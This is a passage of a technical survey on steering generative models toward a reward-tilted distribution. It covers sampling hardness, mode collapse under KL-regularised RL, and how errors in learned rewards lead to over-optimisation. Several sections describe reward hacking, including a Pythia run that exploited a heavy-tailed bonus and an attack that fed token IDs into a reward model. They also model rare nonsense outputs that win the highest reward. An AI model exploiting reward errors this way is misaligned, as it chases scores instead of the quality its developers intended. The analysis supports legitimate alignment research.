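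An ordinary one-step generator can't do this, because it maps each half-finished sample to a single image instead of the range of images it could become. Each half-finished sample has its own deterministic flow from pure noise to the distribution of its completions. Potaptchik and colleagues compute the velocity of this flow from an existing model and train a new network, the Meta Flow Map, to jump straight to the flow's end.

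They prove that the KL divergence from the sampler's output to p* is at most C(1/K + 1/N), where K is the number of steps and N the number of draws per step. C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this bound may be no more favourable than the logarithmic result. The error falls as 1/N once N is large enough, but a strong tilt can require more draws than is feasible.

On a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, steering with two to four draws came closer to the target than the Twisted Diffusion Sampler with 4,096 particles. It also came closer than Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which uses the gradient of the reward at the predicted image and gave far too much weight to the largest mode. In a second test, the target was a chosen mixture of handwritten digits, and the proportions of digits approached the target's as N increased. Both tests measured closeness to p*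 directly, and the results suggest that the difficulty with modes comes largely from having too few good draws.

The large-scale result concerns only reward. For pictures of tabby cats, steering with one draw scored higher than the best of 1,000 unguided images while using less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. Scores on reward models not used for steering did not fall, which is some evidence against reward hacking. But one-draw guidance overshoots in the Gaussian analysis, so we would expect high rewards whether or not the samples follow p*.

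A network can also learn the value of a half-finished sample directly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* joins the early layers of an image generator, which already process noisy inputs, to the later layers of a reward model. Adapting one pair took about 10 hours on a single GPU. The combined network made DPS 3.7 times faster and halved its peak memory use.

The network learns the average reward, however, because training it on the soft value was less stable. This makes SMC less efficient but leaves its limit correct, since intermediate errors cancel. The errors don't cancel in gradient guidance, so the sampler has the same bias as one that uses a single random draw, but less noise. The average reward and the soft value are close when r/β varies little among the possible completions, so the bias is small for mild tilts.

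### What no efficient sampler can do

Better estimates will not remove every obstacle to sampling from p*. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies the most favourable case, where the algorithm can obtain the base model's exact score at any point and noise level. Even then, whether the algorithm can sample from p* efficiently depends on the shape of the reward.

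Linear rewards are easy. If r(x)/β = v · x for some fixed vector v, then on the linear path

score of the tilted model at (x, t) = v/t + score of the base model at (x + (1 − t)²v/t, t)

The proof only requires completing the square. There is no average to estimate, so sampling from p* takes the same amount of computation as sampling from the base model. The blueness reward from the FLUX.1 experiments is linear in the pixels, so this formula would replace guidance in a diffusion model that worked on pixels. But FLUX.1 generates a compressed code that a second network decodes, which makes the reward nonlinear in the code. A learned score may also be inaccurate if the shifted point lies where the network had little training data.

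Some curved rewards reduce to linear ones. Since exp(½z²) is the average of exp(yz) over a standard normal y, a reward that grows as the square of one feature of x gives a mixture of linear tilts. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend this to any smooth enough convex reward that depends on only a few linear features of x. The running time is exponential in the number of features but not in the size of the image.

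Reversing the sign of the square makes sampling hard. Moitra and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can sample from p*, even approximately, for all rewards of the form −c(w · x)², unless NP is contained in BPP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. That containment would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including thousands of scheduling and packing problems for which no one has found a fast algorithm.

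The proof turns a sampler into a puzzle solver. The puzzle, called PARTITION, asks whether a list of d whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. A split corresponds to a string x of d signs, +1 or −1, and it is a solution if w · x = 0, where w is the list of numbers. Let the base model produce every string of signs with equal probability, which makes its score trivial to compute, and set

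r(x)/β = −(d + 5)(w · x)²

A solution has a weight of 1. For any other string, w · x is a nonzero whole number, so the weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are only 2^d strings, so the wrong ones together have less than 0.5% of the weight of a single solution. If a solution exists, a sample from p* is almost certain to be one, so a fast sampler would solve the puzzle.

Because this is a worst-case result, it rules out a guarantee covering every base model and every reward of this kind. Any general method for sampling efficiently from p* must rely on some further assumption, such as a good estimate of h. The theorem also applies to fine-tuning if the training takes a reasonable amount of time, because training a network and then sampling from it is also an algorithm.

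The result does not show that steering toward ordinary image rewards is hard. PARTITION is difficult only when the numbers in the list are exponentially large, and a standard method solves it quickly when they are small. The rewards in the proof are therefore very large, and the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the reward. Moitra and colleagues doubt that such an algorithm exists but have not proved that it doesn't. The base model is also unusual because it has 2^d isolated modes, and one mode gives no information about the quality of its neighbours.

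Sampling from the tilted distribution is certainly manageable when rejection sampling needs few attempts. The average number of attempts is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest possible reward. If one in ten of the base model's outputs passes a pass-or-fail check, each sample from the filtered model takes ten attempts on average. Sampling can be hard, as in the theorem, only when outputs with a high reward are extremely rare under the base model, and even then it may be easy, as it is for linear rewards.

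Huang and colleagues cite the hardness result among their reasons for abandoning the tilted distribution in favour of deterministic control. This reason is weak on its own, because they can't solve their control problem exactly either and instead run a greedy approximation to it. Changing the measure of distance from the base model can help, though. Moitra and colleagues show that the rewards in their hardness proof become tractable under a Wasserstein penalty.

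## Diversity under the tilted distribution

Even a method that reached p* exactly could produce repetitive outputs, because the tilt itself can concentrate probability on a few outputs. How much it does so depends on the base model, the spread of the rewards and β.

### The ratio law

In logarithms, the earlier formula for the ratio of two tilted probabilities is

log( p*(x)/p*(y) ) = log( p(x)/p(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

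Z has cancelled, so no other output affects the comparison.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this law to argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of its target, and would lose it even with unlimited computation and perfect optimisation. They call a target multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and examine three cases in which the target may not be multimodal.

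### Small differences in reward

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, the ratio of their probabilities under the tilted distribution depends only on the reward gap and β. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better output is e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the better output 52.5% of the time, so the target gives nearly all of the pair's probability to an output that people only slightly prefer. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus does not help, because the resulting optimum contains the same exponential term.

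*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty rules out collapse because every output keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities are indeed nonzero, but an output 10^43 times less likely than another will never be sampled in practice.

Comparing only two outputs does exaggerate the problem, though. Suppose the base model has 1,000 equally likely good outputs with rewards spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The effective number of outputs, meaning the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy, is then:

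| β | Effective number of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 960 |
| 0.01 | 272 |
| 0.001 | 27 |

Only outputs with rewards within a few β of the maximum keep much probability. At β = 0.001 this severely reduces diversity, but more than one output remains. The loss matters more if the remaining outputs are minor variations on one answer than if they are different kinds of answer.

A developer may not need such a small β. If half of the base model's outputs are good, with rewards between 0.9 and 1, and the other half score 0, then β = 0.2 makes about 99% of outputs good. Relative to the base model, the best good outputs are then only 1.65 times as likely as the worst good ones. If the bad outputs score 0.8 instead, β must be 0.022 to make the worst good outputs 90 times as likely as the bad ones, and this also makes the best good outputs 90 times as likely as the worst good ones. The tilt can remove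 bad outputs and keep good ones varied only if the reward gap between the two groups is large compared with the spread among the good ones.

### Equal rewards

With a pass-or-fail checker, the tilted distribution keeps the base model's probability ratios between correct answers at every β, so a correct answer that starts 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "reinforcement bias", because each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had.

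Whether this counts as collapse depends on what the target is compared with. It is lopsided compared with an equal split among correct answers, but exactly as varied among them as the base model. The target multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, which is greater than 1, so rare correct answers become more common. On every problem, p* is therefore more likely than the base model to succeed at least once in any given number of attempts.

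Trained models often do worse than this. When Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem prover with GRPO and no KL penalty, it beat the base model on single attempts, but the base model caught up at about 16 attempts per theorem. The exact tilt cannot produce such a crossing, so the optimiser or the model family must have caused it. In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective induces collapse regardless of the algorithm, and they include equal rewards among the causes. For equal rewards, the ratio law supports only the weaker claim that the target does not correct an imbalance already in the base model.

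### Different rewards and different base probabilities

In the remaining case, a common output competes with a rarer but better one. They are equally likely under p* when

β = ( reward of the better output − reward of the common one ) / ( log-probability of the common output − log-probability of the better one )

where the log-probabilities are those of the base model. In the example that GX-Chen and colleagues give, the common output has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the better one has 1.0 and −5.95. The preference therefore flips at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and in their simulation it did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

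| β | Common output : better output |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.7 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 : 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 : 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 : 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 : 11 billion |

The two outputs' probabilities stay within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. A single value of β can make three or more outputs equally likely only if their base log-probabilities fall on a straight line when plotted against their rewards.

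For long responses the change is more abrupt, because small differences per token add up. If two 500-token responses differ in log-probability by an average of 0.05 per token, the more likely one is e^25, or about 70 billion, times as likely as the other under the base model. If the less likely response has a reward that is higher by 1, the two are equally likely under the tilted distribution at β = 0.04. At β = 0.05 the response favored by the base model is still 148 times as likely, and at β = 0.03 the higher-reward response is about 4,200 times as likely. A developer who wants the model to produce both responses therefore has very little room to choose β.

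### What a forward-KL penalty changes

GX-Chen and colleagues show that mode-seeking by reverse KL explains the loss of diversity only when the model is too simple for its target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with several peaks, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread across them. When the model had a separate adjustable probability for each output, both directions reproduced the target. A flexible enough model will therefore be concentrated if its target is, whichever direction is used. Many researchers instead blame the loss of diversity on reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other divergences for this reason.

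"Forward KL" can also refer to the penalty, and this does change the target. Suppose training maximises

average reward − β × KL(base model || model)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(x) + βp(x)/q(x) has the same value Λ for every x. Solving for q gives

q(x) = β p(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the same reciprocal form as the stationary policy that Vojnovic and Yun found for GRPO. It assumes that the base model can produce some output with the highest reward. If only impossible outputs have the highest reward, the forward-KL optimum may give them some probability, which the tilted distribution never does.

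The forward-KL optimum also keeps the base model's ratios between outputs with equal rewards, so rare correct answers stay rare relative to common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that either penalty can produce a concentrated target, but the degree of concentration differs greatly. For two outputs that are equally likely under the base model, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the forward-KL optimum makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, while the tilted distribution makes it about 10^43 times as likely. As β shrinks, the worse output's share falls in proportion to β under the forward-KL penalty and exponentially in 1/β under the tilt.

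Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) argue in *SAGE* that forward KL also often puts probability on outputs unrelated to the reward, and that it does little to improve single-attempt accuracy.

Maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty also does not minimize the forward KL to p*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

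### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. The developer picks a threshold τ above which an output counts as good. Among the good outputs, the one most likely under the base model becomes the anchor, z. The new reward is

r̄(x) = r(x) if r(x) < τ

r̄(x) = r(z) + β( log p(z) − log p(x) ) if r(x) ≥ τ

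Rarer good outputs get larger bonuses. Substituting r̄ into the formula for the tilted distribution cancels p(x) and gives every good output the same weight, p(z) exp(r(z)/β). Outputs below the threshold keep their usual weights.

In the three-output model at β = 1, B is the anchor and the reward of C rises from 1 to 1.41. The probabilities become 23% for A and 38% each for B and C, compared with 27% for A, 44% for B and 29% for C under the ordinary tilt. In training, the algorithm takes the anchor from each batch of samples. When the reward has no natural threshold, it sets τ at an upper percentile of the batch's rewards.

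In the simplest of the three experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was prompted to generate 1 or 2 uniformly at random, with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer. Without MARA, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often. The result supports MARA as a training method, but it does not support the claim that the target causes the collapse. Because both answers earned the same reward, p* keeps the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s, so if the base model produced both, a run that collapsed onto one had failed to reach p*.

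The second experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward. The evaluation sampled ten responses to each of a set of creative prompts and scored them with a second, larger reward model. The comparison includes RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other samples as the baseline for each sample. "Distinct answers" estimates how many of the ten responses differed in substance, and semantic diversity is the average distance between the responses' embeddings.

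| Method | Second reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for distinct answers. MARA with a forward-KL penalty did best on both. With the reverse-KL penalty, to which the derivation applies, MARA's gain in distinct answers was within the noise, and its semantic diversity was the lowest in the table. GRPO and RLOO had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little to restore.

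The third experiment, in drug discovery, used REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecule-generating language models, to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible within 10,000 reward evaluations. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis, and the stricter "amide" task allowed only one type of reaction. REINVENT multiplies the reward by a setting σ, which acts much like 1/β. The table gives the average number of molecules found over five runs, first for REINVENT alone and then with MARA added.

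| Task and reward threshold | σ = 128 | σ = 256 | σ = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis, 0.80 | 6,569 / 6,834 | 6,618 / 6,750 | 6,746 / 6,793 |
| Synthesis, 0.85 | 1,614 / 1,796 | 1,552 / 1,530 | 1,484 / 1,550 |
| Amide, 0.80 | 5,433 / 5,635 | 5,544 / 5,353 | 5,334 / 5,377 |
| Amide, 0.85 | 1,098 / 1,235 | 1,488 / 1,404 | 1,054 / 1,341 |

GX-Chen and colleagues base their main comparison on σ = 128, where MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules than REINVENT alone. At σ = 256, REINVENT alone was ahead in three of the four rows, and on the amide task at the higher threshold its best setting beat MARA's best. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so MARA's advantage is modest at most.

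### Equal shares or the base model's proportions

MARA replaces the base model's proportions among good outputs with equal shares, which is a different judgement about what diversity should mean.

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, flattens the distribution over correct outputs by an adjustable amount. It subtracts γ log p(x) from the reward of correct outputs only, which makes their probabilities under the new target proportional to p(x)^(1 − γ/β). At γ = 0 this is the ordinary tilt, at γ = β/2 a ratio of 15 to 1 shrinks to 3.9 to 1, and at γ = β all correct outputs are equally likely. In a related experiment, they used an entropy bonus on all outputs, which helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on a set of mathematics problems with few solutions.

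*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for equal shares. If some change in the world disables up to a fixed number of correct answers, equal shares preserve the most probability in the worst case, where the disabled answers are those whose loss removes the most probability. In the three-output model without A, losing B leaves 40% under the base model's proportions and 50% under equal shares. The argument depends on assuming the worst case, because if B and C are equally likely to be the one disabled, both distributions lose half their probability on average.

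They also claim that splitting probability equally among the correct answers is optimal for a reward with a small entropy bonus. This is true only in the limit as the bonus goes to zero, since any positive bonus gives wrong answers some probability.

In experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, a penalty that favours equal shares among correct answers raised the success rate within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. The training had no KL penalty, so the baseline method had no preferred mixture of correct answers, and the result does not show that equal shares are better than the base model's proportions. On a single problem, the mixture has no direct effect on this measure, because the chance of at least one success depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. Variety helps indirectly, if a model that has kept several strategies can solve new problems on which its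 most common one fails.

The effect of equal shares also depends on what counts as one output. In MARA's formula, an output is a whole response. A checker that examines only the final answer accepts any text before it, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token of free text multiplies the number of acceptable responses by 100,000. Almost all the responses in MARA's exact optimum would therefore be of the maximum length and consist of arbitrary tokens followed by a correct answer. Training avoids this because it starts from a fluent model, learns only from responses the model samples, and stops early. The tilted distribution avoids it even at the optimum, because nonsense is extremely improbable under the base model.

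Giving each kind of answer an equal share of the probability would be a more sensible goal, but it requires deciding which responses are of the same kind. Lochab and colleagues assume such a grouping in their analysis of collapse, where each "solution" stands for a cluster of responses that share a strategy.

The base model's relative probabilities contain information that a pass-or-fail reward leaves out, such as how fluent a text is. Programs that pass the same tests differ in readability, and the base model has learned which ways of writing them are usual. Giving every passing output equal probability would lose this information, and it would also raise the probability of rare outputs that the checker accepted by mistake.

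The proportions can also represent uncertainty. GX-Chen and colleagues list reflecting uncertainty over competing hypotheses as one benefit of diversity. Suppose two explanations of a machine's failure both pass a consistency check, and the base model gives one 90% and the other 10%. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, the odds should stay at 9 to 1 because the check has not distinguished between the two. Equal shares would discard the base model's information about which explanation was more likely.

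In other tasks, the base model's proportions are not worth preserving. In drug discovery, a molecule counts only the first time it is found, so a sampler that keeps returning common molecules wastes samples. When a prompt asks for a uniform choice between 1 and 2, equal shares are correct because the prompt requested them. If it asked for 1 with a probability of 70%, MARA would still aim for half, and the tilted distribution would still keep the base model's proportions, because a reward that scores one output at a time cannot specify how often each output should appear.

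Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered model is a sound target and that training loses diversity in approximating it. Their theorem-proving results provide some evidence for keeping the base model's proportions. Another method, which gave extra reward to correct proofs that were unlikely under the model, did better on single attempts. Their own method at α = 0.25, which aims for the filtered model, overtook it by the fourth attempt. The two methods also use different training losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target.

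## Errors in the reward

A learned reward is partly wrong about most outputs. Write it as

r(x) = u(x) + ε(x)

where u is the true utility of an output and ε is the reward's error. The tilt exp(r/β) treats a point of error exactly like a point of utility. What p* delivers therefore depends on how large the errors can be, and on whether they fall on good outputs or bad ones. This is a different problem from the overshoot of one-draw guidance, which occurs even when the reward is exact.

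### Independent errors with light tails

If utility and error are independent under the base model, the tilt acts on each separately, because exp(r/β) = exp(u/β) × exp(ε/β). Utility then has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward at the same β, and the error only adds to the KL divergence from the base model.

If utility and error both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the tilt raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of the gain in reward is error. The KL divergence from the base model is 1/β², twice what a perfect reward would need for the same gain in utility. At a fixed KL of K, utility rises by √K instead of √(2K), which is 29% less than with a perfect reward. If the variances are unequal, the gain splits in proportion to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same split for outputs selected by their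 reward.

Weakening the penalty always raises utility here. By a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the average utility under p* goes to infinity as β goes to zero if u and ε are independent and light-tailed and u has no upper limit. The paper calls a variable heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−cs), and light-tailed otherwise.

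The theorem requires a slightly stronger condition than light tails. An exponentially distributed error with mean 1 is light-tailed by this definition, but Z is infinite when β is 1 or less. The theorem holds if Z is finite at every β, as it is for normally distributed errors.

Independence matters more, because real errors probably violate it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except for outputs with utility between −1 and 1, where it is random with variance 4. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility, but the largest rewards come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. At β = 0.5, the average utility under the tilt is 0.49, whereas an accurate reward would give 2. The average never exceeds 1, however small β becomes.

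### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed rewards, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct such a model, they pick a high reward threshold and raise the total probability of outputs above it, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on the same side of the threshold.

Suppose the error exceeds s with probability 1/s³ for every s above 1, and we want to raise its average by 10. With s = 1,000, a model can do this if 0.67% of its outputs have errors above s. The base model produces such outputs once in a billion times, yet the KL divergence is only 0.10. With s = 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0002. As s grows, the model can produce these outputs less often and still raise the average by 10, while their greater rarity under the base model increases the KL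 divergence only logarithmically.

Utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. For a bell curve with variance 1, the average can change by at most √(2K), which is 0.02 in the second case. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models, because a model that chooses one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over whole responses.

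With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so p* does not exist, and the objective no longer gives preference to useful models over useless ones. Kwa and colleagues point out that some models with unlimited reward also have high utility, and that the training dynamics determine which kind emerges, so training may still produce useful outputs.

They also produced the failure deliberately by training the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia with PPO on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The software adjusted the KL weight during training to keep the divergence near a target. The reward still passed one billion, and the model's text filled with "the".

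### What a bounded reward changes

Capping the reward or the response length keeps Z finite, so p* exists. But a rare output with a large positive error in its reward can still get most of the probability.

Suppose half of the base model's outputs are good, with utility and reward both 0.8, and nearly all the rest are poor, with both at 0. One output in a million is nonsense with a utility of 0, but the reward model gives it the maximum reward of 1.

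| β | Good | Poor | Nonsense | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 2% | 0.0005% | 0.79 |
| 0.07 | over 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.77 |
| 0.015 | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

As β decreases, utility rises, levels off and then collapses over a narrow range, while the average reward keeps increasing. In general, outputs with a base probability of δ and a reward advantage of G over typical outputs receive about half the probability when β = G/log(1/δ). If δ starts at one in a million, making the error a thousand times rarer lowers this β by only a third. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and this is far below the point of collapse in this example.

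### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and computed the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a distribution's tail decays. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama responses looked approximately normal. The results for Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

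Since random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one they found had a reward of only 2.2 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n selection could choose from about 1.7 million responses.

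Newer reward models also appear to have light upper tails on ordinary text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) plots scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, which is harmless here. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

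An attack can change this. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by passing the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, even though the two models have different vocabularies. With a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score rose and then fell. However, the theorems concern the tail of rewards under the base model, not under the trained policy. The attack also bypasses the text, which ordinary training does not do.

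None of these tests rules out the nonsense in the earlier table. A sample of 16,000 responses would usually not include an output that occurs once in a million responses, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence about the error in that reward.

### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means that true quality falls while the reward used in training continues to rise. Measuring it with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model stand in for them. A 6-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against the proxies and measured the gold score. With d = √KL, the curves were

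best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n formula, fitted for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. It implies that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the base model's level at four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the score returns to the base level at 7.4 times the peak's KL.

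Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

Both curves at first resemble the Gaussian case, where utility grows as √K, but they later fall, and independent Gaussian errors never make utility decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and utility are dependent, because the reward models they tested had light tails.

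Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula used for reinforcement learning to results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a given amount of preference data can support optimisation. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction f of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

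σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2fM) )

The K part is the limit on how far a KL divergence of K can shift a normal distribution. The M part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so at most about 2fM of the responses relevant to a prompt have any data. The best any method can do is find the top response among these. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.69 more KL. With f = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

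They tested the dependence on M with the 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In one version of the test, they computed the tilted distribution itself by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each of 128 prompts. The best gold score across values of β was nearly linear in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The test cannot detect nonsense too rare to appear among 8,192 samples.

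### Quality at a given KL

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model, but it may not produce a better model at the same distance. The tilted distribution has the highest average reward among all models at a given KL from the base model, but not necessarily the highest utility.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, training with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than training without one, but not a higher gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping does. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

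Lambert states the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares well-tuned KL-penalised training, which remained stable, with a method that has no reference model. Without the reference, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimised severely, while smaller and larger models showed no immediate collapse at similar KL divergences. These results support using a penalty and show that a KL value safe for one model may be unsafe for another. But the controlled comparison by Gao and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it found that the penalty did not improve true quality at a given KL.

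### Capped and pessimistic rewards

The simplest protection is to cap the reward at some value c, which changes the target to

p(x) exp( min(r(x), c)/β ) / Z

Capping the reward at c gives every output above the cap the same boost, so a huge error counts no more than a moderate one. As β goes to zero, the target approaches a filtered model, the base model conditioned on r(x) ≥ c.

Kwa and colleagues also analyse this kind of conditioning. If utility and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average utility of the outputs that pass the threshold c returns to the base level as c rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and utility is unbounded, this average grows without limit.

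For example, let utility follow a standard bell curve, and let one output in 10,000 have an enormous error. The average utility of the outputs that pass is then:

| Cap c | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.02 | 0.01 |

A cap works as long as the good outputs above it outnumber the mistakes, but it also hides real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that, with clipped rewards, would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

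A pessimistic reward subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, such as k s(x), where s(x) estimates the reward model's likely error on output x. The target is still an exponential tilt, but each output's weight is multiplied by exp(−k s(x)/β). In the nonsense example, this would help only if s(x) were larger for the nonsense than for good outputs.

Ensembles of reward models are one way to get such estimates. Averaging the rewards of m models gives a target proportional to the geometric mean of their tilted distributions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance as utility, averaging four models instead of using one raises the utility gain at a fixed KL from 71% to 89% of what a perfect reward would achieve. Taking the lowest of the m rewards is more cautious, since one low reward is enough to reduce an output's weight in the target.

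Neither version guarantees that the target exists. If two independent errors each exceed s with probability 1/s³, the smaller one exceeds s with probability 1/s⁶, which is still a heavy tail. Models trained on the same comparisons may also share their errors. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy keeps the reward and changes the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to control reward errors and propose adding the chi-squared divergence,

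½ × average over x from p of ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 )²

where q is the model in training. KL averages the logarithm of q/p over the model's outputs, whereas chi-squared in effect averages the ratio itself, so a millionfold increase in an output's probability costs far more.

With a chi-squared penalty alone, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the target

q(x) = p(x) × max(0, r(x) − t) / β

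where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above t, instead of exponentially, and outputs below t disappear. Huang and colleagues use both penalties together, which keeps every probability positive. If rewards span a range R, no output then becomes more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the base model, up to a constant factor. The corresponding limit for the tilted distribution is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.01, these are about 100 and 10^43.

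In the nonsense example at β = 0.01, the chi-squared target produces nonsense 0.002% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the tilt. The same β does not mean the same strength under the two penalties, so it is fairer to compare the ranges of β for which at least 98% of outputs are good. That range is about 0.022 to 0.2 under the tilt and about 0.00001 to 0.4 under the chi-squared target.

The reason for choosing this divergence is a bound on the damage that errors can do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

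average |ε| over q ≤ √( C × average of ε² over p )

where C, the average of q/p over the model's outputs, equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Reward models learn from samples of the base model, so their training reduces the average of ε² over p, and the penalty limits C. At β = 0.01 in the example, the bound is 0.0014 for the chi-squared target and about 1 for the tilted distribution.

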